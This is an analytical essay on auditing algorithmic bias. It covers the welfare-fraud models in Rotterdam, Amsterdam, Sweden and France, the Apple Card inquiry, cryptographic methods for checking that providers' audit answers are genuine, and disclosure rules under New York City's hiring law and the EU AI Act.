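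| System | The model | Data on people | Which flags were right, by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Runnable file and source code | Individual training records | Not disclosed |
| Amsterdam | Several versions, with code | Totals from tests that the city ran | Disclosed |
| Sweden | Not disclosed | Records of 6,129 investigated claimants | Disclosed |
| France | Code for two retired versions and a redacted copy of the current one | National totals | Not disclosed |

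### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some only had to send in documents, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes. The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which applied up to nine tests to a person, such as whether they were female, and corrected some of the errors of the trees before it. The trees' outputs were added together and rescaled to give a score between 0 and 1.

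Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED published their analysis of Rotterdam's model in 2023. The city's first reply to their request included the source code, a list of variables and its own performance tests. Obtaining the model file took about another year. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The file behind the charts turned out to contain the individual records, without names or labels showing who had broken the rules. By then, the public had waited six years for a full picture of the system, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023).

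The journalists ran two kinds of test. In the first, they scored the people in the training data and compared how many from each group were in the top 10%. In the second, they made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. They did the same with the other variables. This is paired testing, like changing the name on a CV, but it starts from the records of roughly 12,700 real people. The source code helped by revealing more than 130 dependencies between variables that the altered records had to respect (for example, a parent must have at least one child).

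The two tests often produced different results. Parents were overrepresented among the high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but the factor was only 1.09 when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else. Much of the gap therefore came from other things that parents tend to have in common, such as a past relationship. Language had a more direct effect. People who had not passed the city's Dutch requirement were almost twice as likely to get a high score as those who had, and still more than 1.5 times as likely when only that variable changed. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

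Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, and almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed. When the journalists repeated the tests on synthetic records, men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged, although changing gender alone still raised women's scores. The penalty for being a woman is therefore well established, but whether the city flagged more women than men depends on who was receiving welfare, and the journalists had no representative records of recipients.

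None of these tests involved looking inside the trees. Someone with unlimited black-box access and the same records could have produced the same figures, although having the file meant that the city could not limit the queries or falsify the answers. The training data also pointed to a likely cause, which queries could not have done. The model relied most heavily on age but had almost no examples of young adults to learn from. Age mattered nearly three times as much as the next most important variable, and changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the young scoring highest. Yet people under 27 made up only 0.4% of the training data, or 52 people, compared with 6.9% of the city's recipients.

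The missing labels left the largest hole. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients, and the journalists could not tell which half. They therefore could not compare error rates, or check whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. (Unreliable fraud labels would have complicated that comparison anyway, since some cases came from anonymous tips and from investigations of particular neighbourhoods.)

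The journalists found that an invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely as an invented single Dutch man to be flagged. They had chosen traits they already knew raised the score, so the figure shows how far such traits can add up but gives little information about the typical gap between migrants and other residents.

The development records mainly affected the city's credibility. Its code included a script that checked whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Rotterdam said that other internal assessments did find bias, and that it changed the variables four times but could not remove the bias. It accepted the journalists' overall findings. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says the investigation forced the city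 to suspend the model, but the city had suspended it in 2021, well before the investigation was published.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications go to investigators. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each variable contributes to a score.

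When journalists asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately. European data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports received confusion matrices for the model before and after the city tried to correct it, covering eight demographic splits on three sets of applications.

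The city had picked one measure of fairness, the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The matrices allowed the journalists to calculate others. For the first version of the model, they were:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
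| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city's measure also makes the gap look smaller than the false positive rate does, at about 1.3 to 1 instead of 1.7 to 1, because

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group with nothing to investigate

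and that last share was 53% for Dutch applicants but only 40% for the others. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and its measure does that. But an applicant who has filled in the form correctly would presumably care more about the false positive rate.

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a decision, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

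To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Among applications that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the rest. They did the reverse among applications that had not merited investigation. This almost closed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western nationalities. But the journalists also compared parents with other applicants, which the city had not done, and found that the gap between those two groups had widened.

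The gap in the fourth measure also widened. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which slightly overstates the case. As with COMPAS, different base rates prevent an imperfect model from equalising every measure, but a better model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once.

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers,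 whose errors fell more heavily on the same two groups in the city's test.

Even with this much access, nobody has established why the bias flipped. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off score was too low, which would explain why the model flagged more people but not why the bias changed direction. Chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, then a 22% higher share among women would be a gap of 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6. That gap could easily be due to chance, though the same 22% difference would be stronger evidence if the model had wrongly flagged larger shares of both groups.

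Openness changed the finding. If the city had published only its results after reweighting, Smart Check would have looked like a success. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for the tool still gives that impression. It marks the tool as out of use, but it omits the pilot's results and states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

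The journalists had to trust the city's totals. The city could not recreate its own split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain. It seems unlikely that the city falsified its figures, given how badly the disclosed results reflected on the project.

Some of the opposition did not depend on any measurement. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables but still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

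### Sweden's outcomes without a model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to select claims for temporary parental allowance, which compensates parents who stay at home with a sick child. For three years the agency refused requests for information from journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, including requests for figures it had already published in its annual reports. It argued that disclosure would help fraudsters. But a supervisory body that had examined the model in 2018 agreed to give the journalists the data behind its report.

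The data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017 and recorded whether investigators found a mistake in each claim. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random sample made the audit possible because it shows who claims the benefit and how often each group makes mistakes, regardless of whom the model would have flagged. The table gives the first group's rate divided by the second's.

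| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged, among people without mistakes | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree and degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

In the last three comparisons, the agency could have used Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, that its flags were at least as reliable for the group it selected more often. The agency could not use this defence for women. Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model selected them more often and was right about them less often, so the finding about women holds on all of these measures.

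Men made up 43.9% of the random sample, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so women's selection rate was probably between 1.3 and 1.7 times men's. Both rates were low, since the model selected only about 0.5% of 977,730 applicants.

The journalists also obtained a description of a fairness test that the agency had designed after the criticism. They applied it to the 2017 data and found that the model would have passed. A group fails the first step if, for example, its share of the people selected is half or double its share of the random sample. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of the people selected could have fallen to 22%, or about 3.5 women for every man, before they failed this step. Graduates did fail it, but every group passed the second step, which requires a group's share of correct flags to roughly match its share of all flags.

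This was in some ways the strongest finding in the four welfare cases, although it concerned the agency that had disclosed least. With six thousand outcomes, the journalists could answer a question that could not be answered from Rotterdam's complete model. But they could not identify the cause, because without the variables nobody outside the agency could tell whether the model used gender directly or something associated with it. The supervisory body had also released a separate version of the data for each characteristic, so the journalists could not examine women with a foreign background as a group.

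The cause may never become public. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened a case in June 2025. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier, and IMY closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency said it stopped because it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

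### France's code without outcomes

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, gives a risk score to each of the more than 13 million households that receive its benefits. Le Monde obtained the source code under freedom-of-information law, and Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* explains how the two organisations analysed the version used from 2014 to 2020. It has 33 variables. Each value of a variable, such as having children or not, adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the total becomes a score between 0 and 1:

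risk score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

With the code, the journalists could calculate exactly how each characteristic affects the score. Receiving disability benefits, having a low income and being divorced all raise it, and a high income lowers it sharply. Some effects look arbitrary. The score goes up if a household last emailed the agency three or four months ago, but down if it did so more recently or five months ago. A score of 0.52 corresponds to a total of about 0.08, and a score of 0.6, the journalists' estimate of the usual cut-off, corresponds to a total of about 0.41, so the timing of an email can be enough to take a household over the cut-off.

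The journalists had no household data to run through the code, so the group comparisons are much weaker than the findings about variables. They reported an average score of 0.33 for a family with a stable income and 0.66 for someone who works and receives disability benefits. To get these averages, they worked out the lowest and highest possible totals for each profile and treated every total in between as equally likely. Real households would not be spread so evenly. For example, having teenagers raises a parent's score, but parents of teenagers are often old enough that their age lowers it.

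CNAF released totals for more than 700,000 investigations that the model had triggered since 2019. In 35% of them the household had to repay money, and in 17% the agency owed the household money. But CNAF did not break the totals down by group. Its director said in 2023 that the agency had never audited its models for bias.

The dispute has since moved to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, where 25 organisations want the algorithm banned. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the French ombudsperson supported the claim of discrimination in an opinion to the court. In January 2026, CNAF published the code of its current model. The plaintiffs replied, in Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), that they had a copy of a 2025 internal study in which the agency acknowledged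 discriminatory effects. CNAF's ethics committee, however, saw no direct discrimination against single-parent families.

Both statements could be true. Direct discrimination depends largely on which variables a model uses, which anyone can check in the code, while discriminatory effects depend on which households it flags. The new code is also for a different version of the model from the one at issue in part of the case. In early 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) was still asking for the variables in the version CNAF used when it made the challenged decision.

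### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and made the lending decisions. The regulator could demand confidential records. It examined the bank's policies, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers.

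In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results, and the bank could cite factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments for the decisions that individuals had complained about. But the department criticised the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

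In this case, the records refuted the allegation. Spouses who share their money can have very different credit histories, for instance if one has only ever been an additional user of the other's card, so a married couple may not be the matched pair it appears to be. The public could see only the spouses' credit limits and sexes.

The department's test misses any gap that arises from differences in credit history, because it compares people with similar histories. Rotterdam's parents similarly looked much less disadvantaged once everything but parenthood stayed the same. If women more often have thin credit files because the household accounts are in their husbands' names, a lender could give them lower limits on average and still pass the test. Outsiders also cannot repeat the analysis because the applications are confidential, so readers have to rely on the regulator's competence and independence.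 Lighthouse Reports, by contrast, published its Swedish data and code.

### Why these systems and not others

These cases are not a random sample. Lighthouse Reports (2023) and its partners made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam became the centre of their series because it was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over so much. The Apple Card drew attention because two of its unhappy customers were famous.

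The welfare agencies were also more open about models they were not using. Rotterdam had paused its model more than a year before it released the file. Amsterdam's was still in development when the journalists asked for it. CNAF at first gave them old versions in full but blacked out most of the variable names in the current one. The exception is the live code CNAF published in 2026, after years of campaigning and a lawsuit. Agencies using models they have never tested may well have worse problems than Amsterdam, which invited scrutiny partly because it had worked hard on fairness.

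These cases therefore cannot show how common bias is in welfare models, or how often deeper access would change an auditor's verdict. Measuring either would require the same records from a random sample of agencies, including unwilling ones. Journalists cannot compel agencies to hand over records. Regulators sometimes can, but New York's regulator used its powers on a single bank after a public complaint, and Sweden's regulator closed its case once the agency had switched the model off.

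## Checking that disclosures match the system in use

In Amsterdam, journalists had to trust totals that the city calculated for them, and many auditors depend on the provider in a similar way. The evidence a provider supplies may not reflect the system in use. Researchers have developed several ways to check whether it does. Some need only the provider's answers, while others need its full cooperation.

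### Comparing answers with data the auditor already holds

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, analysed a check that works with black-box access:

1. The auditor collects cases with known correct answers and keeps them private.
2. The auditor sends the cases to the provider, which returns its system's answers.
3. The auditor calculates the parity gap and compares it with the permitted limit.
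4. The auditor counts the wrong answers. If there are more than a working system would plausibly give, the answers probably did not come from the system in use.

The scan reader, for example, misclassifies 18% of its patients. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 other scans of similar patients, diagnosed by the same doctors, and the answers given in the audit are wrong for 25% of them. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the 7-point difference. The auditor would have good reason to doubt the answers even if the flag rates were equal.

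The check assumes that the provider does not know the auditor's correct answers, so a public test set offers no protection. It also assumes that the error threshold is loose enough for an honest system to pass. Under these assumptions, the auditor can calculate in advance the probability of detecting false answers, which depends on the number of cases, the threshold and how far the correct answers are from equal selection rates. If the correct answers have equal selection rates, the probability is zero.

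(The published formula for this probability appears to have a sign error, since it can give results above 1. With the sign corrected, and correct answers whose distance from equal rates is a tenth of the threshold, it gives about 20% for 100 cases and 98% for 1,000.)

The formula assumes that every system within the threshold is equally likely. The experiments were less encouraging. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated false answers about celebrity photographs and employment in Minnesota, using up to 5,000 cases. For smile recognition, the largest gap the check could miss shrank towards zero as the number of cases grew. In the other tests, the check could still miss some unfairness however many cases the auditor used.

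The strength of the check depends on how hard the task is. Honest models all do well at recognising smiles, so the auditor can set a strict threshold. The check would probably be much weaker for a tool like COMPAS, whose predictions were wrong for about 35% of the defendants in ProPublica's data. Most of the work in running the check is labelling the cases.

### Hiding which cases the auditor examines

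Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use cryptography to keep the auditor's selection secret:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases that represents real use.
2. The provider runs its system on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short fingerprint that would expose any later change to the table.
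3. The auditor draws a random sample and retrieves those answers by private information retrieval. The provider combines an encrypted request with the whole table without being able to read the request, and only the auditor can decrypt the result.
4. The auditor calculates the gap. It also compares a few of the answers with ones it already knows, either from independent labelling or from the provider's public service.

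The provider cannot learn which answers the auditor retrieved, and the auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit. The chance of detecting false answers is

1 − (1 − q × share of answers that are false)^k

where k is the number of answers the auditor already knows and q is the probability that the provider does not recognise one of these cases as a check. If 5% of the answers are false and q is 0.8, the auditor has an 18% chance of detection with 5 known answers and an 87% chance with 50.

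The table shows the results for false answers that conceal half of a model's true gap, when the auditor knows 50 answers.

| Data and groups | True gap | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 points | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

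Large gaps are easier to protect than small ones, which is what an auditor would want. But these percentages come from formulas, not from trials with a provider, and they probably overstate the benefit of hiding the selection. In all seven comparisons, the paper calculates the figure for hidden selection as if the false answers removed the whole gap, and the figure for the ordinary audit as if they removed half. This difference in assumptions accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

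The method takes little time to run. A table of 128 kibibytes can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and retrieving an answer from it took about a millisecond. Retrieving one from a table of 8 gibibytes took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the initial set-up, and the provider also has to process many more cases than the auditor examines. A regulator would need the power to make the provider take part. The result also provides little information about people unlike those in the candidate set.

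### Proving fairness without revealing the model

A provider can also prove a claim about its model while keeping the weights secret. It first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an auditor verify a statement about the committed model without learning anything else about it. The statement might be that the model's parity gap on a certain dataset is below 5 points. If the statement is false, the provider has a negligible chance of producing a proof that the auditor accepts.

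Such a proof leaves two questions open: whether the dataset resembles the provider's clients, and whether those clients get their answers from the committed model. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, address both in three phases:

1. Certification. The provider commits to a model and a dataset, and proves that the model's gap on that dataset is within a public limit.
2. Use. The provider and each client sign the request and the answer. The client sends the auditor a fingerprint of the exchange, which reveals nothing about its contents.
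3. Audit. The provider proves that the gap among its actual clients is within the limit. It also proves, for a random sample of the exchanges, that the answers came from the committed model.

The proof guarantees that the provider used the committed model for all but a small share of requests, and that the gap in the recorded answers is within the limit. This depends on clients giving truthful information and on the provider, auditor and clients not colluding. Each request also has to include the client's group, so the method doesn't work for many hiring tools and lenders. If the provider inferred the groups with BISG instead, the proof would certify a gap based on the wrong labels.

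The client's part took 0.23 seconds per request, compared with about four minutes in an earlier system for a network of only 130 parameters. The later audit averaged 0.005 seconds per request for a logistic regression (a simple weighted formula) and 9.7 seconds for a network of 42.5 million parameters. At the slower rate, auditing a million requests would take nearly four months.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, avoid proving individual answers. They use the model's weights and published statistics about the population to calculate an upper limit on the gap. For a logistic regression it is

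0.25 × |sum of (weight × difference between the groups' averages)| + 0.5 × sum of (|weight| × largest distance of anyone from their group's average)

Suppose a model has one input with a weight of 2, the groups' averages differ by 0.1, and nobody is more than 1 from their group's average. The limit on the parity gap is then 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.05. A parity gap can never exceed 1, so this limit doesn't show whether the model is fair. Almost all of the total comes from the second term, which accounts for the person furthest from their group's average.

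Every experiment had the same result, with limits ranging from 1.17 to 11.74 for logistic regressions and from 9.95 to 2,021.59 for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the limit as a score for comparing models with the same architecture. Even that use looks doubtful, because two networks trained on the same census data scored 57.0 and 54.8, although their measured gaps were 9.5 points and 0.7 points. The system is fast, taking 343 seconds on a laptop for a network of 47 million parameters, but its proofs are not yet useful to a bias auditor.

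Large language models are harder to check this way. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At 15 minutes per answer, the roughly 7,600 answers in OATH's audit would take 79 days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a language model with secret weights achieves a stated score on public text. The proof could confirm which model a provider tested, but the score does not measure differences between groups.

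Proofs can also cover training. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents one for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, as Rotterdam's model did. The proof shows that a committed model was trained on a committed dataset, without revealing either. A regulator that could also inspect the dataset would know it was the one used for training, but would still have to check whether the labels were correct.

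### When a pass expires

An audit result applies only to the version the auditor tested. Providers update models for ordinary reasons, such as new data or a change in the market, and an update that improves accuracy can still widen a gap between groups. Audits of a complex organisation can take months, so the model may change before the auditor finishes.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies which model updates preserve the fairness gap measured in an audit. The provider gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's answers and says what kinds of model it might switch to. The auditor estimates the current gap, then searches the possible replacements for models whose gap is the same within a tolerance. A "weak" audit finds one such model, and a "strong" audit finds them all. The provider can then switch to an approved model and keep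 its passing result.

If the list of possible replacements is finite, the number of cases that suffices for a weak audit is of the order of

18 ÷ tolerance² × ln(8 × number of possible models ÷ accepted risk of error)

With a tolerance of 5 points, a 5% risk and 1,000 possible models, the formula gives about 86,000 cases. A million possible models would raise this only to about 136,000, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of models. These numbers are sufficient, but a real audit might need far fewer cases. If the possible replacements could produce any pattern of answers, however, no number of cases is enough.

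Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS data and on students' grades, replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest (a combination of decision trees). With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 points for the students. These errors appear to conflict with the paper's statement that they stayed below a tolerance of 0.5 points. A 2.3-point error could easily change the verdict on a model close to the limit.

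For small updates, simple arithmetic may be enough to show that a tool still meets the audit's limit. A provider could rerun the audited cases after every update and report the share of answers in each group that have changed since the audit. If at most 1% have changed in each group, each selection rate has moved by at most 1 percentage point, and the gap between groups by at most 2. A tool that passed with a gap of 2 points, under a limit of 5, would stay within the limit on those cases unless more than 1.5% of the answers in at least one group had changed.

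Language models are harder to cover because developers update them often and may not know in advance what the next version will be. A model can also change while keeping its name, as Facchini found. Ajarra and Basu suggest continuous monitoring of language models but leave it to future work.

### Disclosures on paper

Most disclosures come with no proof or test of their accuracy. Advocates of AI transparency often compare them to the nutrition facts on food packaging, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* treats the American experience with those labels as a warning. It describes an "enforcement gap" between what the law requires companies to disclose and what anyone does to check that the disclosures are accurate.

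In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped checking them by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Federal law gives competitors, but not consumers, the right to sue, and competitors have their own interests. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over a pomegranate drink, while the Federal Trade Commission investigated POM's own health claims.

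The 48% figure is over thirty years old and concerns two vitamins, so it cannot indicate how many AI disclosures are wrong. The comparison is still worrying, because food is easier to check than AI. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice without the manufacturer's help, but nobody can measure the size of a training dataset by querying the finished model. The agencies that would have to investigate also have few AI experts.

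Some claims about training data are easier to check than others.

| Claim | Possible check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cleaned or filtered the data | Inspect the code | Whether the code covers every step |
| The data came from varied sources | Ask whether particular items are in the data | Whether the replies are true, unless the auditor can see the data |
| The model trained on these records | Compare the probabilities it gives them with those it gives to unseen records | Whether the developer left other records out |
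| The data contain no personal information | Try to make the model reproduce some | Whether the model trained on information that it never repeats |
| People consented, or data workers received fair pay | Investigate complaints | Most of it, because the model's behaviour reveals nothing about either |

The third row matters most for bias. An auditor may be able to confirm that a developer trained on the scans it disclosed, but it is very hard to confirm that the developer disclosed every scan it used. If the missing scans came mostly from one group, the auditor's estimate of that group's share of the training data would be wrong.

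Data owners can make some checks easier by planting unique markers in their data before a developer collects it. Signs of a marker in the trained model are strong evidence that the developer used the data. Developers could also commit to a dataset before training by using a cryptographic fingerprint. But the fingerprint changes completely if a single character changes, so it cannot show that two slightly different copies of a document are essentially the same.

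*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* recommends that lawmakers give one agency clear responsibility and enough resources, and that they create ways to check any required disclosures that cannot currently be verified. But an accurate disclosure is not necessarily useful. After US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies faced less risk from declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly state that all its datasets may contain bias, which would be true but would not help an auditor decide where to look.

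## What laws and public buyers require to be disclosed

Few agencies are as open as Rotterdam was. Without voluntary disclosure, an auditor gets only what a law or contract requires the provider to disclose. New York City's hiring law, the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's new AI law deal with decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. California's AB 2013 covers the data used to train generative AI. US federal purchasing rules for language models mainly target political bias.

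### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, an employer in New York City may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool and publish a summary of the audit. The summary gives selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

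The city's rule requires the auditor to use historical data, meaning results from real use of the tool, if there is enough of it. If not, the auditor may use test data, but the summary must explain why and describe where the data came from. Several employers can pool their historical data in one audit, but an employer may rely on that audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

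The auditor therefore sees outputs and group membership, and the public sees totals. The auditor has less than black-box access, because the law does not entitle the auditor to run new cases through the tool.

The ban on inferred demographics keeps the errors of methods such as BISG out of the ratios, but it also excludes everyone who did not state their sex or race. Suppose 300 men and 300 women state their sex, and the tool selects 30% of each group. Another 200 men and 200 women leave the question blank, and the tool selects 50% of those men and 20% of those women. The published impact ratio would be 1.00. Counting everyone, the tool selected 26% of women and 38% of men, so the true ratio would be 0.68. The summary must give the number of people in the unknown category, so a reader would know that 400 were missing from the ratio.

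The law requires no error rates. It also requires no figures on age or disability, although an employer could easily discriminate on either.

Few employers seem to publish anything. Student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses a tool that falls outside it, or uses no tool at all.

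The city has done little to check whether companies comply with the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of its enforcement. DCWP, the city department responsible, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the right office. Complaints are also a poor basis for enforcement because rejected applicants rarely know that software made the choice, let alone how it treated everyone else.

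### Who has to prove what

An employer also has little to gain from publishing. A low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, whereas the maximum fine listed by Cen and Alur is $1,500 per violation. (For comparison, they list fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover under the EU's Digital Services Act.)

The incentive to disclose also depends on the audit's null hypothesis, because whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare this hypothesis to a legal presumption.

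With a limit of 5 points, records of 100 applicants per group would usually be inconclusive, like the sample of 100 patients per group in the scan example. An employer who discloses only that many is fairly safe if the law presumes compliance, but fails if it presumes a violation. In the second case, even an employer whose tool selects exactly half of each group needs records of about 770 applicants per group to show compliance, and so has a strong reason to disclose more.

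The reversed presumption is hard on small employers, who may never have 770 applicants in each group. Discrimination law has long used a compromise that shifts the burden of proof partway through a case. Under Title VII, the US law on employment discrimination, a claimant must first show that a practice has a disparate impact, and the employer must then show that it is job-related and necessary. The claimant still needs the employer's figures to show disparate impact. The European Court of Justice addressed this problem in the 1989 Danfoss case, about a pay system that employees could not understand. It held that if women's average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate, which it could not do while keeping the system opaque.

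New York's law has no presumption at this stage because it sets no minimum ratio. The employer must publish the ratio, but the law does not require it to act on a low one.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 10, providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

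European data protection law treats data on race as a special category, which organisations generally may not process. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The provider has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Because of the ban on sharing, an outside auditor might never see the records that the provider used to check its system for bias.

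In May 2026, the Parliament and the Council agreed on a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. It extends this exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use them, but still requires the processing to be strictly necessary. It also postpones the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

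Once the duties apply, what people can see will depend heavily on who they are:

- The public gets an entry in an EU database, with the system's purpose and a brief description of its data and logic.
- Organisations that use the system get instructions, which should include its performance for specific groups "when appropriate".
- Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand the documentation. If that is not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, to organise tests.
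- The market surveillance authority gets full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

The regulator can get full access to the data and nearly complete development records, far more than an auditor gets in New York. Source code does not include a trained model's weights, however, and the Act mentions access to those in its rules for notified bodies, the private firms that certify some systems before sale. Providers of hiring tools assess their own products, so no outsider has to examine a tool before an employer buys it.

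The Act requires logs of a high-risk system's use but does not require an employer to record which group each applicant belongs to, so even the regulator may be unable to calculate selection rates for men and women. The Act also sets no fairness measure or maximum gap between groups, so two regulators could reach different verdicts on the same figures.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must publish a summary of the training data, and the European Commission can evaluate these models through an interface or demand their source code.

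### What US agencies must ask vendors

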